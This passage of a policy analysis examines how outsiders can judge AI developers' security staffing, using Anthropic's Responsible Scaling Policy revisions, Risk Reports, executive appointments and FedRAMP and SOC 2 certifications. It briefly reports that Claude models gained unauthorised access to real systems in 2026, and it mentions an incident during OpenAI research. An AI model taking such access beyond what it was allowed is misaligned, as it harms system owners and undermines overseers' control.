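The 5.2% was only just inside the expected range. At a company with 1,000 employees, it would be 52 people, two more than the minimum, and reclassifying three borderline employees would lower the share to 4.9%. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic chose whom to call "security-adjacent" with the target in mind, though an outsider could suspect it because the margin is so narrow. Anthropic did publish the exact figure, when writing "more than 5%" would have hidden how close it was.

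Staying in the range would have required continuous security hiring. If a company with a 5.2% share hires nobody for security, its share falls below 5% once total headcount has grown by 4%, which takes about three weeks at a company that doubles in size every year. To reach the top of the range at the same total headcount, Anthropic would have needed nearly twice as many people in security and security-adjacent roles.

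### How version 3 dropped the number

Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026. The contents page of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer lists an ASL-3 Security Standard, which had contained the staffing estimate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has no staffing percentage either. Its changelog describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite but doesn't mention removing the 5–10% estimate. In an appendix, Anthropic explains that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". It now prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue about its risks, and which attackers that argument should cover.

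A few references to resources remain in version 3.4. As in version 2.2, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources". Anthropic also plans to "resource and complete" ambitious security research projects, and to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It doesn't list staffing among those protections, though one could argue that maintaining them includes keeping at least 5% of staff in security. Outsiders can't check whether resources are "sufficient", whereas they could at least compare 5.2% with 5–10%.

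A larger change affects Anthropic's incentive to spend on security. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic could have to pause further training until that security was in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped the AI evaluation organisation METR develop the idea of such policies, calls this kind of rule a "forcing function". Suppose a pause costs a company $10 million a day, and 20 extra engineers would end it 30 days sooner. The company should be willing to pay up to $300 million for them. If it can continue training without them, it no longer has that reason to hire them.

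Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing even where its commitments don't require it.

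*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The honesty argument is fairly convincing for pauses, since pausing alone could be very expensive, but less so for the staffing estimate, which Anthropic had met and which didn't depend on what its competitors did.

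A better argument for dropping the 5–10% range is that a fixed share can make a company hire the wrong number of people. If Anthropic hired 1,000 salespeople, a 5% minimum would call for about 50 more security staff, even if the salespeople created much less security work than that. AI agents that do security work could also reduce the number of people needed. These are good reasons not to require the range, but Anthropic could still report the share every year.

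### Security goals in the Roadmap

Version 3 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which Anthropic grades itself. Anthropic says these goals are not "hard commitments". The table lists the security goals and their status, taken from the current Roadmap and from *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of goals it has completed or changed.

| Goal | Target date | Status on October 19, 2026 |
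|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Achieved, with two projects |
| Study how Anthropic could work under extreme security, using a small prototype | September 30, 2026 (originally May 15) | "Broadly achieved", but with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of model weights | September 30, 2026 | Achieved |
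| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats | January 1, 2027 | In progress |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | In progress, with goals added for data centres and platform security |

The Roadmap's update log contains some of the best evidence that Anthropic's security resources were limited in 2026. On May 5, Anthropic postponed the study of extreme security by four and a half months because it wanted "the relevant resources" for the broader list of improvements. About a month earlier, it had started moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Even with that help, it apparently didn't have enough of the right people or equipment to do both at once. The delay doesn't show that the permanent team was small, since any organisation has to set priorities, but it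 does suggest that borrowed product engineers couldn't easily replace whoever was working on the study.

Anthropic made a similar choice about physical security. The original goal included physical controls to match the isolated networks the company was simulating. In October, Anthropic reported that it had concentrated on testing how much the restrictions would slow work, and had not focused on physical controls "in favor of other work". It still marked the goal as completed, so the status alone does not show the omission.

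Anthropic writes that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link", yet it aims to complete only a strong majority of the improvements on its list. If a company fixed 18 of 20 weaknesses, an attacker might get in through one of the other two. The goal makes more sense if Anthropic fixes the most dangerous weaknesses first, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing the full list and its priorities.

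In February, Anthropic named seven candidate research projects, and it later chose one of them plus a project that wasn't on the list. The six it didn't choose included continuous vetting of employees in high-risk roles and a plan to identify and protect its most valuable training methods. Anthropic may have done some of this work elsewhere in the company. Vetting in particular could take a lot of staff time, because someone has to investigate the people it flags.

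Anthropic will probably need more people, whether employees or contractors, to carry out the October additions to the Roadmap. It added physical security for data centres because it was building more of its own.

### What the Risk Reports add

Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models' dangers and its protections. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic judged that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its ASL-3 models, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that judgement. The judgement is about outcomes, so it gives little indication of how many people Anthropic needed.

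The same report gives figures for a programme that pays outsiders to find ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic offered up to $45,000 for each new method that worked across many questions, and the programme averaged more than 100 active participants a month. That money pays for safeguards against misuse, so it doesn't count as security spending.

The August 2026 report contained more about weaknesses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused blog post about the report, notes that after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all activity on sensitive computing clusters. The blogger argues that Anthropic's case for its security relies heavily on that coverage. To close the gap, Anthropic would need engineers to connect the remaining systems, and investigators to follow up on alerts, although AI could do much of the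 alert sorting.

The August report also described how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to use models they weren't supposed to, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They had access for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took model weights or customer data. The fast response suggests that qualified staff were available at short notice. The long delay in detection points to missing monitoring, which more staff might or might not have fixed.

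Outsiders have limited means of checking such reports. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic, objecting to the company's claim that its normal safeguards would have stopped the incidents. Without the logs, the office wrote, this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate". Claims about the security of model weights are at least as hard to check, because the evidence would also help thieves.

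Some people see much more of Anthropic's risk reporting than the public does. The company shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and shares its decisions and the reports with its board and the trust that helps choose the board. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted version. Outside reviewers must get an almost unredacted copy if a report covers models that can automate AI research and omits information needed to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for an outside review at any time. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their conclusions without revealing confidential details. If they were given staffing figures, they could judge whether the security team was large enough and publish that judgement without the figures.

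### Other developers' frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies as of December 2025. Eleven of them covered the security of model weights, including all five in the table below. The exception was Naver, a South Korean company.

| Developer | Framework | What leads to stronger protections | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|
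| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability | Deployment and development |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | A model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" | Deployment and development |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | A model makes a catastrophic scenario significantly easier to carry out | Deployment and development |
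| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Experts rate a model's risk from low to critical | Deployment and development |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Quantitative tests of misuse and loss of control | Deployment only |

The frameworks create different pressures to spend on security. A company that may have to stop development has a strong reason to hire security staff before its next model is ready. A company that only has to delay release can keep training while it improves its defences, though a thief could steal the unreleased model in the meantime. On paper, xAI's framework gives it the weakest reason of the five to prepare early. Whether these conditions change hiring depends on how likely managers think the company is to actually stop.

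The wording also leaves companies a lot of freedom. In the passages that METR quotes, OpenAI promises "appropriate security controls" while it develops models with High capability, and Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" for models that cross its thresholds. A company could meet such a promise with 20 people or 500, depending on who decides what is appropriate. All 12 frameworks include some form of accountability, but an auditor has to decide most of what "appropriate" requires.

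### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for their models, according to a provision that METR quotes. The law covers cybersecurity practices as well as dangerous capabilities. A developer that ignores its framework therefore breaks the law, whereas breaking a voluntary promise would mainly damage its reputation.

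This should make frameworks more reliable, but it may also make them vaguer. If a company promised in its legal framework to keep 5% of its employees in security, a few resignations or rapid hiring in sales could put it in violation, even if its defences were as strong as before. Its lawyers would probably advise it to promise "adequate" staffing instead. Anthropic keeps its legal obligations separate from its voluntary policy, which it says is not meant to cover every requirement of laws such as SB 53.

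Under a measure in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by METR, companies that sign the code define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't yet reached. That gives them a chance to hire before they need stronger protections. If a company needs nine months to recruit and train a security team, but its next model will reach the higher level in six, the team will be ready three months late unless hiring has already begun, and the company will need another way to close the gap. Investors and regulators can therefore use a published risk level as a sign that a company will soon need more staff, even if the company never says how many.

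Regulators could also ask for staffing figures in confidence. This would keep the figures from attackers, but the public would have to trust the regulator to notice and act if a team was too small.

### What scores for published promises measure

METR found that almost every framework covers the security of model weights, but a 2025 study of AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House gave the companies an average score of only 17% on the same subject. The results are compatible because METR recorded whether a framework addressed the subject, while the 2025 study scored what companies had publicly disclosed about keeping their commitments.

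A low score can therefore mean that a company took few security measures or that it published little about them. If a scoring system gave equal credit for six measures, a company that had taken all six but published evidence of only one would score 17%, the same as a company that had taken only one and published evidence of it.

Companies can reasonably reply that secrecy sometimes improves security. Anthropic removes some details from its public Roadmap to avoid "giving too much information about our current protections to threat actors". A scoring system that rewarded every extra detail could give its highest marks to a company whose disclosures helped attackers. But a company-wide staffing figure carries little of that risk. Anthropic published its 5.2% staffing figure without revealing which systems those employees protected or when they worked. The 17% average is good evidence that companies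 had disclosed little about how they protected model weights, but weak evidence that they had few people doing so.

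## Do appointments and announcements show real investment?

Developers say little about their security budgets, but they announce who leads their security teams. An appointment shows that someone experienced is in charge, and adds at most one person to headcount. Announcements of new security measures are better evidence if they describe a specific change with a date, and better still if the company gave something up to make the change. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 meets that standard better than any appointment at the companies below.

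### Who leads security

Matt Knight joined OpenAI in 2020 as its first security employee, according to Storyboard18 (2026). He became chief information security officer (CISO) in September 2024. In October 2024, OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey, who had been CISO of the data company Palantir for more than six years, according to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*. Maginative's *Former Palantir CISO Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI* reported that the two men shared the title. Knight left in January 2026, which presumably made Stuckey the only CISO. OpenAI therefore gained one security leader and lost another in about 15 months.

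Anthropic's first CISO was Jason Clinton, who joined from Google in April 2023, according to Databricks' *Jason Clinton*. Anthropic later replaced him with Vitaly Gudanets, who had been Netflix's CISO for nearly four years, and made Clinton his deputy (Hill, *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*). Because Clinton stayed, the change added one person to the team. The Stack noted that Anthropic was also hiring for incident response and cloud security at the time, which is slightly better evidence of a growing team than the appointment itself.

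John Flynn has run security at Google DeepMind since May 2024, after senior security jobs at Amazon, Uber and Facebook, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*. He can presumably also call on Google's security staff. A company-wide security chief at Meta would have to protect Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp as well as AI models.

xAI's arrangements are less clear. The Org's *Bruce A*, an entry in an unofficial directory of company staff, lists a senior director of security who spent ten years at the FBI and then worked on security at Twitter. In January 2026 xAI advertised for someone to run its security operations centre, the team that watches for intruders, at $110,000 to $170,000 a year plus shares (xAI's *SOC Manager* (2026)).

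| Date | Person | Post | Is the main job to defend the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Jason Clinton | CISO, now deputy CISO, Anthropic | Yes |
| May 2024 | John Flynn | Vice president of security, Google DeepMind | Yes |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone | Board member, OpenAI | No, oversight |
| October 2024 | Dane Stuckey | CISO, OpenAI | Yes |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine | Member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board | No, oversight |
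| After April 2023 | Vitaly Gudanets | CISO, Anthropic | Yes |
| June 2026 | Clint Gibler and Mike Aiello | Leaders of OpenAI's Cyber work | No, mainly other people's software |
| August 2026 | Dali Rajic | Chief revenue officer, OpenAI | No, sales |
| November 2026 | Dan Driscoll | Senior national security counsellor, OpenAI | No, advice |

The four people OpenAI appointed in 2026 all have backgrounds in security or defence, but probably none of them adds to its core security headcount. Rajic came from the cybersecurity company Wiz, but Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes the job as part of an effort to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. OpenAI announced on November 2 that Driscoll, a former US Army Secretary, will advise on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security.

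### What power do these posts carry?

A security chief normally proposes a budget and hires staff within a limit set by someone more senior. At Anthropic, that person is probably the chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, who, according to Anthropic, oversees security along with product, computing, infrastructure and data science. This arrangement makes it easy to move product engineers to security in an emergency, as Anthropic did in April 2026. In ordinary times, though, the security team has to compete for engineers with teams that bring in revenue and report to the same executive.

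Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, took charge of securing the company's internal systems and in August 2026 reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to that work, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The figure comes from one unnamed person. Sottiaux is not OpenAI's security chief. If the figure is right, OpenAI may have chosen him because engineers follow a product executive's priorities, or the security chief may not have been able to move that many people alone.

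The best sign that a new security chief has changed something would be a security team that grows faster than the rest of the company over the following year. Growth in the first few weeks probably reflects plans the company made before the appointment. A chief might also improve security without hiring anyone, for example by getting managers to accept stricter access rules, but outsiders would rarely see that.

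Board members have authority over the whole company but usually don't hire security staff. Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) reports that Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, when the company was trying to persuade sceptics that it took safety seriously. He also joined the board's new Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee at first included Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Knight, then head of security. In September it became an independent body under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and the four members OpenAI named did not include Altman or Knight. This left the committee better placed to criticise management, but the head of security apparently no longer sat on it with the directors.

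OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) says the committee can delay a model's release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The description doesn't mention power over budgets, and delaying a release does little to protect the model weights. The committee may have influenced hiring, because in the same document, which sets out recommendations OpenAI was adopting after the committee's review, the company promises "additional staffing to deepen around-the-clock security operations teams". This promise doesn't specify the number of hires, so OpenAI could have kept it by hiring only a few people.

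OpenAI said the committee oversaw the review of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, which is some evidence that the committee does real work. But OpenAI's August account of its training pause doesn't mention the committee, so it's unclear whether the directors asked for the pause or just heard about it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has since joined the committee, which covers all of OpenAI. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the board of the company's for-profit arm, so he can't vote there on a security budget.

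Fontaine, a national security expert, has less direct influence on the budget, because Anthropic's trust only helps choose directors, who would then have to persuade management to spend more. Advisers have even less power, because they can give valuable warnings but someone else decides whether to pay for the remedy. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity official, was advising OpenAI on security in 2024, and Gudanets has served on a council of security chiefs that advises Amazon's cloud business. To show that an adviser or council mattered, a company would have to publish a recommendation and what it did in response.

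### The tightening reported in 2025

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its internal security (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*, 2025). The changes included stricter vetting of staff. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. Under a practice called "information tenting", employees could see only the projects they were cleared for. People working on the o1 model, for instance, could discuss it only with colleagues who had access to the project.

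These articles all rely on the same newspaper report, so they don't confirm one another. The report has some support from OpenAI, which had said in September 2024 that it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation". The restrictions didn't cover everything. AsiaOne reported in 2026 that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details of many unrelated projects, although OpenAI said it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls.

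The evidence that OpenAI also enlarged its security staff in 2025 is weak. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* says the company had been "aggressively expanding" its security operations, citing the appointments of Stuckey and Nakasone. But Stuckey had joined about nine months earlier, and Nakasone sits on the board, not the security team. The team may well have grown, since OpenAI was advertising for security engineers in March 2025, but two appointments from 2024 don't show by how much.

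The reported trigger doesn't fit the measures very well either. OpenAI is said to have sped up the changes after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers. Anyone with a customer account can collect those answers, so fingerprint scanners and offline servers would not have prevented this. DeepSeek's success may have convinced OpenAI that its methods were worth stealing in other ways too. Some of the tightening had certainly begun earlier, because o1 came out in September 2024.

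### Specific changes and general promises

| Date | What OpenAI announced or reportedly did | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Promised more staff for round-the-clock security operations | Nothing, without a number |
| March 2025 | Raised its top reward for reporting a flaw to $100,000 | The published reward rules |
| March 2025 | Said it was "growing our security program across several dimensions" | Nothing, though job postings give hints |
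| July 2025 (reported) | Introduced biometric controls and kept systems offline by default | Nothing directly, but an auditor could inspect both |
| December 2025 | Promised to invest in safeguards and work with outside experts | Very little |
| August 2026 | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | The length, but only from OpenAI's own account |
| August 2026 (reported) | Moved a quarter of its production engineers to security | Nothing, without the total number of engineers |

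Vague promises are easier to keep. OpenAI's statement about "growing our security program" would have been true if its security team had grown by one person in 2025. The December promise, in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), is mainly about misuse of its models, so even large spending on it might not protect OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to meet legal requirements, describes a "risk-based approach to allocate resources effectively", which would be compatible with almost any budget.

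Some statements are specific but still hard to convert into headcount. A quarter of OpenAI's production engineers would be 100 people if it had 400 and 300 if it had 1,200. Some of those engineers may also have been among the 250 people in its security sprint, and the report doesn't specify how long they were to stay.

### Programmes that protect other people's software

Anthropic and OpenAI both run large programmes to help outsiders find and fix security weaknesses, which can easily be mistaken for spending on their own defences. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos model so that they could secure their software. Anthropic's Cyber Mission and OpenAI's Daybreak are also aimed at improving security outside the companies. OpenAI says its cybersecurity action plan aims to widen access to defensive tools for trusted users across society.

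Even OpenAI's *Security* news page mixes work on protecting OpenAI with work on helping others defend themselves. Of its nine posts from August and September 2026, at least three were about giving cyber models or tools to outside defenders. In one post, Brockman spends some time on how OpenAI defends itself and more on ten steps for other organisations, several of which involve OpenAI's products. News coverage can mislead in the same way. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* opens with Brockman's decision to replace the head of sales, though its headline could suggest an article about protecting OpenAI.

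Gibler announced a move to OpenAI in tl;dr sec's *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security*, and wrote that future colleagues there felt a moral responsibility to secure the world's software. Gibler also believed that OpenAI had "easily already spent millions" on securing open-source software and critical infrastructure. Most of that money wouldn't count as security spending.

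A useful way to classify such work is by whose systems would become less safe if it stopped. Ending a programme that checks a hospital's software would leave the hospital less safe and the AI developer about as safe as before. Open-source software is harder to classify because the developer may use the same code as everyone else, in which case a repair protects both. Some experts also do both kinds of work. Knight led OpenAI's defences as well as its security research and product development, which produced Aardvark, an AI tool for strengthening software. Counting Knight as one full-time defender would have slightly overstated the staff time spent on defence, and the same could be true of less senior staff who divide their time.

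### Are costly acts better evidence?

Economists use the term "costly signal" for an act that only a committed person or company would find worthwhile. For example, two companies might each gain $10 million in sales and goodwill by looking secure. The careful one values the protection from 100 extra security engineers at $60 million a year, while the careless one values it at $20 million. If the engineers cost $50 million, hiring them would leave the careful company $20 million ahead and the careless one $20 million behind, so only the careful company hires them. A $50,000 press release would be worthwhile for both companies, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

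By this standard, OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident was a fairly strong signal. Besides the two-week pause, the company immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work before letting that work resume. OpenAI wrote that the stricter standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

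The signal is weaker because it followed a crisis. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the changes to that breach and to OpenAI's finding that an upcoming model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. After a public failure, a company has more to gain by looking secure. If that gain rose from $10 million to $40 million in the example, the careless company would also hire the engineers, because doing so would leave it $10 million ahead. Its defences would be as strong as the careful company's while the engineers stayed, but it would have less reason to keep paying them once public attention faded.

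Measures that are hard to reverse are therefore better evidence of real investment. A company can restart training after a two-week pause and return borrowed engineers to product work, but it can't as easily undo a redesign of its computing clusters. OpenAI, for example, said in August that it had reconfigured its research environment to remove shared services that might be vulnerable. But the cost of a measure is a poor guide to how much it helps. Hiring a famous executive might change very little despite being expensive, and blocking internet access by default might stop many attacks at low cost.

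Many security announcements follow bad news. OpenAI disbanded an earlier safety team after several of its leaders quit, then replaced it with a safety committee, according to Fortune (2024). In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. About three weeks later, OpenAI announced its next security sprint and improvements to its rewards for outsiders who report flaws, which *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* (Hale, 2026) also covered.

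Some of this timing could be coincidence. If incidents happen at random, on average once every *m* days, the chance that an unrelated announcement comes within *d* days after one is 1 − e^(−*d*/*m*). With an incident every 60 days on average, about 39% of unrelated announcements would come within 30 days after one. Larger rewards for finding software flaws would do little to protect against a microphone in a meeting room, so OpenAI may also have planned them before the arrest.

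Security appointments can also help developers sell to governments. Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment one day after it launched models for US national security customers (Wiggers 2025, *Anthropic appoints a national security expert to its governing trust*). *From Palantir to OpenAI* (heise online) mentioned Stuckey's experience with public authorities alongside OpenAI's work with the Pentagon. xAI has sought an engineer with US security clearance, at up to $440,000 a year, for a version of Microsoft's cloud reserved for government work (xAI, *Security Engineer*).

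Security added for commercial reasons is still real security. A government customer can refuse to buy without specific controls, which usually puts more pressure on a developer than public criticism does. However, the developer may apply those controls only to the service it sells to the government. An engineer who secures that service counts towards core headcount, but might never work on the clusters where the company trains its next model.

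## What do certifications and government authorizations prove?

Certifications and government authorizations show that outsiders checked particular controls on particular systems, usually those that handle customers' data. A developer could probably pass these checks with five to ten security staff, so passing shows only that it has at least a very small security team. The checks show even less about the clusters where developers train unreleased models.

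### How the main schemes work

SOC 2 is an audit by an accounting firm that the company selects and pays, carried out under the rules of the US accountants' professional body. The company describes the system it wants examined. The audit must cover security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and accurate processing. A Type I report covers whether the company's controls were well designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, so controls that were never put into practice should fail. The report lists the tests and any failures, but companies normally show it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

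ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks, and explains which controls from a standard list it will use or leave out. A certification body first reviews the documents, then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year, and companies often publish it without the audit report. The standard requires the company to provide the resources its security needs, but does not set a number of staff. ISO 42001 applies the same method to how a company develops and uses AI, so much of it concerns effects on users and society rather than intruders.

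The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks cloud services for US government agencies. A provider lists the systems it will include, documents their controls and hires an assessor that the programme recognises. Under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) introduced in June, the assessor must finish no more than three months before the provider applies. For the lowest class, a SOC 2 Type II report from the past year can replace that assessment. Outside assessors return annually. The public can see an entry in an online marketplace, and agencies can request the evidence behind it.

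Providers can choose between two versions of FedRAMP. Rev5, the older one, uses a long catalogue of controls, while 20x relies more on automated checks of security settings. In May, FedRAMP (2026) started calling its approvals "certifications" instead of "authorizations" and replaced its low, moderate and high levels with classes A to D, although companies still use the old terms. The class depends on how much evidence the provider has agreed to supply, and FedRAMP warns agencies not to treat the classes as direct equivalents of the old levels. Each agency must still decide whether a service is safe enough for its own data.

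The US Defense Department has its own impact levels, based on how sensitive the data is. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency decides whether to authorize a service, partly from the evidence in the FedRAMP assessment. It expects yearly reassessments but publishes little of what it finds.

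Some credentials that companies list involve no outside auditor. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) is at Level 1, which is based on a questionnaire the company fills in about itself.

### What the six developers hold

The table shows the main approvals for six Western developers. For Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, it covers only government approvals, though Google's and Microsoft's clouds have also had SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates for years.

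| Developer | Service | Approval | Date | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise, three specialised versions of ChatGPT, API Platform and Codex | SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001, and ISO 27701 for privacy | Current on July 28, 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Government versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | FedRAMP 20x Moderate | April 27, 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API | SOC 2 Types I and II, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 | Undated | Anthropic |
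| Anthropic | Claude for Government | FedRAMP High | Undated | Probably Palantir |
| Anthropic | Claude in Amazon Bedrock | FedRAMP High, impact levels 4 and 5 | June 2025 | Amazon |
| Anthropic | Claude in Amazon's Secret region | Impact level 6 | Undated | Amazon |
| Google | Gemini for Government | FedRAMP 20x | Listed in May 2026 | Google |
| Microsoft | Azure Government | FedRAMP Rev5 | Listed in May 2026 | Microsoft |
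| Meta | Llama in Amazon Bedrock | FedRAMP High, impact levels 4 and 5 | June 2025 | Amazon |
| xAI | Grok for Government | None yet; seeking FedRAMP High | In process since April 10, 2026 | Nobody |

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) provides the details for its commercial products. Two further products, ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, have only two of the three commercial approvals. The claim "OpenAI is certified" is therefore incomplete without the product's name.

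OpenAI's FedRAMP approval came through a fast track for AI. When FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to chatbots for federal workers, ChatGPT Enterprise was the only service on its list, and OpenAI planned to obtain approval at the Low level by early November 2025. OpenAI announced Moderate approval in April 2026. This was a pilot approval, as FedRAMP didn't grant its first full 20x certification at the equivalent class until November 2, 2026. xAI chose the older route. According to FedScoop, a High approval on that route involves more than 400 controls and could take a couple of years. Grok's FedRAMP listing still showed no authorizations in late November.

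### Approvals that belong to somebody else

A developer can sell to the government without its own FedRAMP approval if it puts its model on a cloud that already has one. FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use* reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had typically needed to do this. Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025) describes approvals that Amazon's government cloud received for hosting those models, though the headline could suggest that Anthropic and Meta had themselves passed a test.

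Anthropic tells public-sector customers that FedRAMP and the impact levels apply to cloud services, and that "AI models are software components, not cloud services".

Claude for Government is harder to classify. Anthropic calls it a standalone application with FedRAMP High authorization, but in May 2026 the FedRAMP marketplace had no entry under Anthropic's name and two for the data company Palantir. Anthropic joined Palantir's FedStart programme in April 2025 to offer its Claude application to agencies (Business Wire's *Anthropic Joins Palantir's FedStart Program to Deploy Claude Application*). Companies in that programme run their products inside Palantir's approved systems (RTTNews' *Palantir's FedStart To Bring Anthropic's Claude AI To U.S. Government*), so Anthropic probably inherits much of its authorization from Palantir. FedScoop reported that Anthropic was also interested in getting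 its own authorization, which it may have received since May.

The difference matters for headcount because it determines whose employees do the work. Suppose an agency can use either Claude in Amazon Bedrock or the government version of ChatGPT. The main security tasks would be divided roughly as follows.

| Task | Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Government version of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the data centre | Amazon | Whoever operates the data centre |
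| Update the software that runs the model | Amazon | OpenAI |
| Watch the service for intruders | Amazon | OpenAI |
| Decide which agency staff get accounts | The agency | The agency |
| Guard copies of the model on research clusters | Outside the assessment | Outside the assessment |

In the Bedrock example, the assessor would have almost no reason to notice whether Anthropic had five security staff or 500. The ChatGPT approval does involve OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI (2026) credits its security and engineering teams with putting the required measures in place, collecting evidence and going through reviews. A single developer can have both arrangements. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, OpenAI runs that service itself, while customers run another product, ChatGPT Gov, in their own part of Microsoft's cloud.

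### Why research clusters usually fall outside

FedRAMP exists to protect government data, so its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires providers to include only systems "likely to handle federal customer data" or likely to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The scope is deliberately narrow so that providers don't have to review components that make no difference to the service's security.

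A developer can leave the cluster that is training next year's model out of a government authorization's scope, because that cluster normally holds no agency's data and agencies don't depend on it. After the model's release, the copy that serves agencies comes within scope, but the copies on research clusters can stay outside. A thief needs only one copy and would presumably choose the least protected.

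SOC 2 and ISO 27001 give companies even more freedom over scope. A developer could include its training clusters, but customers mostly want to know whether their own data is safe. *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, a document from the reseller Carahsoft about Anthropic's approval under a Texas state scheme, identifies the audited system as Anthropic's "production environment", which handles customers' requests. Anthropic likewise describes its SOC 2 and ISO credentials as applying to its commercial products.

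These approvals have little to do with preventing the theft of model weights. For example, Amazon holds FedRAMP High and impact level 5 approvals for a service that hosts Llama, even though Meta lets people download Llama's weights. The approvals still make sense because agencies need to keep what they type into the model secret.

The July 2026 Hugging Face incident fits the same pattern. It began in a research test, less than three months after OpenAI announced its FedRAMP approval. A test environment without agency data would normally be outside the assessors' scope, so the incident doesn't show that they did poor work.

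Approvals for customer products provide some evidence about research security. If employees use the same login system for customer products and research, and an intruder could reach government data through it, the assessor should examine that system. Stronger logins, staff training and laptop checks would then protect the research clusters too. Research security benefits much less if government customers have a separate system.

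### The smallest team that could pass

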